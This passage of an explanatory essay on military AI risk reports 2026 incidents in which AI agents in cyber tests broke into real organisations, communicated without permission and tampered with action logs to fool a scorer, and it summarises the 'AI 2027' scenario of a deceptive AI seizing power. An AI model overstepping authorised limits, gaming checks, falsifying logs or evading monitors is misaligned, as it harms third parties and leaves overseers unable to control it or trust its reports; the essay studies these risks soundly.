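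The usual comparison is with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two American regulators, an investment company's program began selling about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to an index of American shares. The program based its selling speed on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points during the day, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Some specialists dispute how much the first program mattered, and American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders.

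Some writers fear a similar "flash war", though CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that most writing on military AI concentrates more on risks than on the bargaining advantages AI might bring. In a short story published in 2018 by NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, automated advisers take the United States and China into a limited nuclear exchange within about an hour. Afterwards, China says its systems were only responding to Vietnamese manoeuvres. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this would happen, but it includes the realistic complication that a third country's movements could start the cycle.

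A circuit breaker at the Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The pause worked because all orders for the contracts went through an exchange that could monitor them and stop everyone at once.

Two hostile armed forces would have to build most of that themselves. They would need a trigger that both could detect, such as the number of armed drones within a certain distance of the border, and a way to pause at the same time, since a side that stopped alone would be vulnerable. The order to pause would have to get through jamming, and drones would need something safe to do when it arrived, because an aircraft can't just stop in mid-air. The pause would have to last long enough for people to talk, which takes much longer than five seconds, and it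 could not reverse any deaths that had already happened.

A country could limit its own software without any agreement. If A's system needed an officer's approval to send more than 40 drones, the cycle in the example would reach that limit in about two minutes, whatever B's software did. An enemy who discovered the limit could attack with far more than 40 drones while the officer was still deciding. A's commanders would therefore be tempted to raise the limit, particularly if they believed B had none.

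## Tests of current AI models and scenarios of misplaced trust

Unlike the engineers in the border example, who know the rule their own software follows, developers of large language models have no such rule to read, so they learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it. In some 2026 tests that should have been sealed off from the internet, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computers of real organisations.

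These incidents are very weak evidence about most drones, which run small specialised models that recognise objects or steer. They are more relevant to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by using other software. Armed forces want agents for planning, cyber operations and command, and the Pentagon has signed agreements with some of the same companies.

### What OpenAI believed about its test

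In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. To measure the most they could do, it left out some of the safeguards used in its public products. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install programs through an internal service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service, used them to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

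OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. Many of these agents had written in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assigned task.

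The agents were trying to cheat by learning how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly assumed that the program would also check their method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had warning signs before the break-in. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the internal service. Security staff repaired it and the company restarted its tests within days, but the leaders of the response did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but had not run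 it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

This is some of the clearest evidence for step 4, in which leaders do not learn of a gap in their control. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents and trusted them, while a team in the same company had seen agents get through. The evidence doesn't extend to step 1, because although commercial or national rivalry may have encouraged OpenAI to restart quickly, neither investigation established that.

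METR's inquiry had serious limits. OpenAI agreed to its scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential information. The investigators spent six days on the premises and could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 very long records. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected that this method would fail if the models were conspiring. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it.

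The basic facts are fairly certain because OpenAI's and METR's accounts agree on them, but the agents' motives are less certain. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. One of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### One contractor and several companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had believed, and had told Claude, that the exercises built by the security company Irregular had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic was initially able to reach had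 not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a fourth incident, in which one of its models broke into a real system in January. The company did not learn of it until August, about seven months later.

The models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. It had written that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated.
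- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, and carried on in all four runs.
- An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task, but the command to stop did not work. It then broke into another organisation's systems.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic instead blamed recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or had tried to hide what they did.

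Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run, altering the evidence to make the internet look more real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued in most replays, which made its earlier decision to stop less reassuring.

Anthropic admitted that it had been too quick to infer what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Its first explanation was wrong even though it had complete records and some of the world's best specialists on its own models. An officer who asks a planning agent to explain a recommendation will usually have only the agent's answer to go on.

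Google made its own incident public in September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered the protected systems of three companies in May after mistaking them for authorised targets. It guessed passwords in one run and found exposed ones in two others. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and the company did not consider the model's behaviour misalignment. Anthropic's first verdict was similar, so Google's deserves some caution unless comparable experiments support it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) adds that Google learned of the breaches at the end of July and decided it did not need to disclose them publicly.

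Meta, too, blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular. It said its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to a report reproduced in Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) also connects OpenAI models with Irregular's faulty test environment. Irregular has since said it fixed the known problems and added safeguards.

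Several rival companies held the same false belief because they used the same contractor, so comparing their assurances would not have exposed the mistake. A defence ministry that bought agents from three of them might think it had three independent safety assessments, when all three depended on one badly configured network.

Better barriers would have prevented many of these breaches, but not all of the models' behaviour. In a July test, the UK government's AI Security Institute told models which systems they could attack and named some that they could not. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 occasions on which models went beyond those limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, in an incident the institute reported the next day, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online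 after testers had deliberately given it internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### Why a good test result may not carry over to use

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Claude might behave this badly. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

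The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The overall rate was low because the situation was rare. It could become common in a war, where an agent might well face an order to succeed, conflicting information and a target it can't reach by permitted means.

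Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Newer models may do better.

Suppose a planning model gives dangerous advice in 10% of crises when it treats them as real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see dangerous advice in only 2% of them. A minister who received their honest report would underestimate the danger by a factor of five. Military exercises may be especially easy to recognise, because armed forces label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. Those labels would also let a model recognise the exercise.

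Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful on the real internet. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing when its surroundings were real, so such a statement is poor evidence of how a model would behave in real use.

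Training can fix behaviour in one setting and leave it almost unchanged in another. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, described an experimental model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. An official who judged that model by talking to it would have trusted it far too much.

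Anthropic's replays of the 2026 incidents show similar unevenness. Researchers put newer models at the point where an older one had made a harmful decision, and counted how often each held back on its next move:

| Decision replayed | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing harmful software | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model turns to systems near its target | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
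| Opus 4.7 finds a real company | 17% | About 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 would have had a perfect score if Anthropic had tested it only on the first decision, and testing only the second would have suggested no improvement. Both decisions were single moves that continued another model's work, so they are a rough guide to what either model would do on its own task.

Training can also have unplanned effects. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and thinks this may be why other agents learned to communicate without permission. Cheating and forbidden communication both became more common during one training run.

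Models have improved. In the simulated exercise where Mythos 5 caused severe harm about 80% of the time, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Clear instructions also helped. In replays of its run, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice on those systems forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and a firm note from the user reduced it to zero. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

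Monitoring has also improved. Anthropic says its new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably catches this behaviour. But another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. This resembles automation bias (step 3), in which a human supervisor trusts a machine too much, except that here the supervisor is also a machine.

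Anthropic believes such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack a computer. That is probably right for an office worker, but a military cyber unit would give Claude that instruction, and might use fewer safeguards so that Claude could do the job. Some armed forces are therefore among the users whose conditions most resemble those of the tests that went wrong.

A thorough inquiry also takes longer than the Pentagon's schedule allows. Anthropic's initial agreement for METR to investigate its incidents lasts eight weeks, while the Pentagon wants to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days.

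### How trust goes wrong in "AI 2027"

Some writers have tried to work out what could happen if governments relied on much more capable agents. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, rivalry with China leads the United States to trust the wrong AI:

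1. China steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays only a few months behind. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research.
2. By late 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, does most of that research. Staff find evidence that it is deceiving them, and someone leaks the story.
3. A committee of company and government officials fears that a pause would give China the lead. It keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, and the warning signs fade.
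4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of people's. Agent-5 passes its tests and gives excellent advice, so officials rely on it more and more.
5. Both countries let AI direct new factories and build large numbers of robots, including weapons, because each fears the other's buildup.
6. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves themselves. In 2030, once they no longer need people, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

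In the other ending, the committee slows down, replaces the deceptive model with ones whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.

In AI 2027, officials have a sensible reason to go further at every stage before the last. Agent-5's advice is good, its tests are clean, and refusing it seems to help China. AI 2027 argues that training rewards a model for appearing honest and useful, which is not quite the same as being honest and useful. The difference becomes harder to detect once AI does work that people can't follow. As a precedent for the factories in the scenario, AI 2027 cites the Second World War, when governments rapidly converted car plants to make weapons. The scenario also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people.

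In terms of the four steps, rivalry leads officials to demand less proof, decisions move to Agent-5, and its supervisors can't detect its errors. The officials who keep Agent-4 in use have at least heard the warning, but they misjudge their control when they take the disappearance of the warning signs as evidence that the problem is gone.

The scenario's dates have changed several times. Its authors wrote that they were much less certain about events after 2026, and some of them already expected the main advances to come later than in the scenario. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of programming roughly three years later than their previous model had. In spring 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier. These revisions affect when the story might happen much more than whether officials would behave as it describes.

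Critics have disputed both the forecast's dates and the events it describes. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal showed that one of the forecast's growth curves reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The forecasters accepted some of the corrections and changed their model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions take decades to adopt powerful technologies, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The slow progress of American military AI supports their argument, although a government that felt close to defeat might move much faster.

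Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the scenario gives attackers extraordinary technology and defenders very little. If AI can invent new weapons and cure diseases, he argued, people should also have better ways to detect and stop a biological attack. This is a good objection to the ending, but it is weaker if the defences depend on the AI that everyone wrongly trusts, as they might by that point.

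### Which parts of the scenario have evidence

Several parts of the race ending have some support, but the later parts, in which the AI acts on its own long-term aims, are still conjecture.

| Event in the race ending | Closest observation by December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Coding agents have a crucial role in AI engineering | Evidence of an early form |
| Tests miss dangerous behaviour | Anthropic's tests before release missed serious recklessness | Good evidence |
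| Leaders see a warning and continue because of China | US orders favour speed, but OpenAI and Anthropic halted some work after the breaches | Mixed evidence |
| AI secretly pursues long-term aims | Agents hid actions to pass a test, with no long-term plan found | Conjecture |
| AI designs a successor loyal to itself | No known case | Conjecture |
| Officials give AI broad authority | Software proposes targets and plans, while people keep formal approval | Partial evidence |
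| AI runs weapons factories and robot forces | No known case | Conjecture |
| Rival countries' AIs conspire together | Agents from one company cooperated without permission | Conjecture |

Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the third great danger of a race. In discussing the use of AI in research, they say they think the world may already be seeing the early stages of an "intelligence explosion". But faster research doesn't show what aims the resulting models will have.

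OpenAI's agents came closest to the deception in the scenario. Of the agents whose records METR examined, at least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with the log of their own actions, and about 7% used a method that could make the log show one command while another ran. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool an automated scorer, not people, and they tampered only in small trials. An agent willing to falsify a log for a better score is still very different from one that spends years planning to seize power.

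The companies also responded differently from the committee in the story. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found signs of a problem. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run. But neither company was at war or believed that China was about to overtake it, so their conduct is only weak evidence of what a government would do under that pressure.

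A government's trust in AI could be badly mistaken even without a conspiracy. Suppose a defence ministry asks an AI agent to certify that 1,000 drones will obey an order to stop, and judges the agent by how many it certifies. If 100 drones can't pass, an agent that cheats as OpenAI's did might alter the test or the record. The minister would then believe she could stop every drone when she could stop only 900. Investigators have observed behaviour resembling each part of this example, but not in a weapons programme.

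### Smaller wars and highly capable AI

*AI 2027* focuses on the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether other conflicts, such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, could be nearly as important a source of catastrophic risk. They think such conflicts probably make a great-power war more likely and increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. They also suggest that these conflicts could make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI, but call this their most speculative claim.

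They offer three hypotheses about how that could happen. First, war may create pressure to choose less safe products. Second, a state that has lost many of its officials may let AI take over intelligence, coordination and decisions, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. Third, the confusion of war may make a failure harder to notice, trace to its source and stop.

All three hypotheses depend on smaller states or armed groups obtaining AI capable enough to be dangerous in this way, which they might do by downloading models that developers have published in full. Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen. Ukraine's two-week approvals of new equipment fit the first hypothesis, but the equipment is mostly drones, and nobody has shown that a misaligned AI gained power in any current war.

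The Hugging Face attack provides a little evidence for the third hypothesis. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, but nobody established that OpenAI's agents were responsible until days later, even though this happened in peacetime and both companies were willing to cooperate. Officials at a defence ministry attacked this way during a war would probably have blamed the enemy. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing would help only after the country responsible had discovered what its own agents had done.

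Stopping the agents could also be harder. OpenAI could shut down its own tests and lock away the model that led the attack. A developer that had published its model in full could not do the same to copies running on an army's computers. The army itself would have to recognise the problem and be willing to switch off a system it was relying on to fight.
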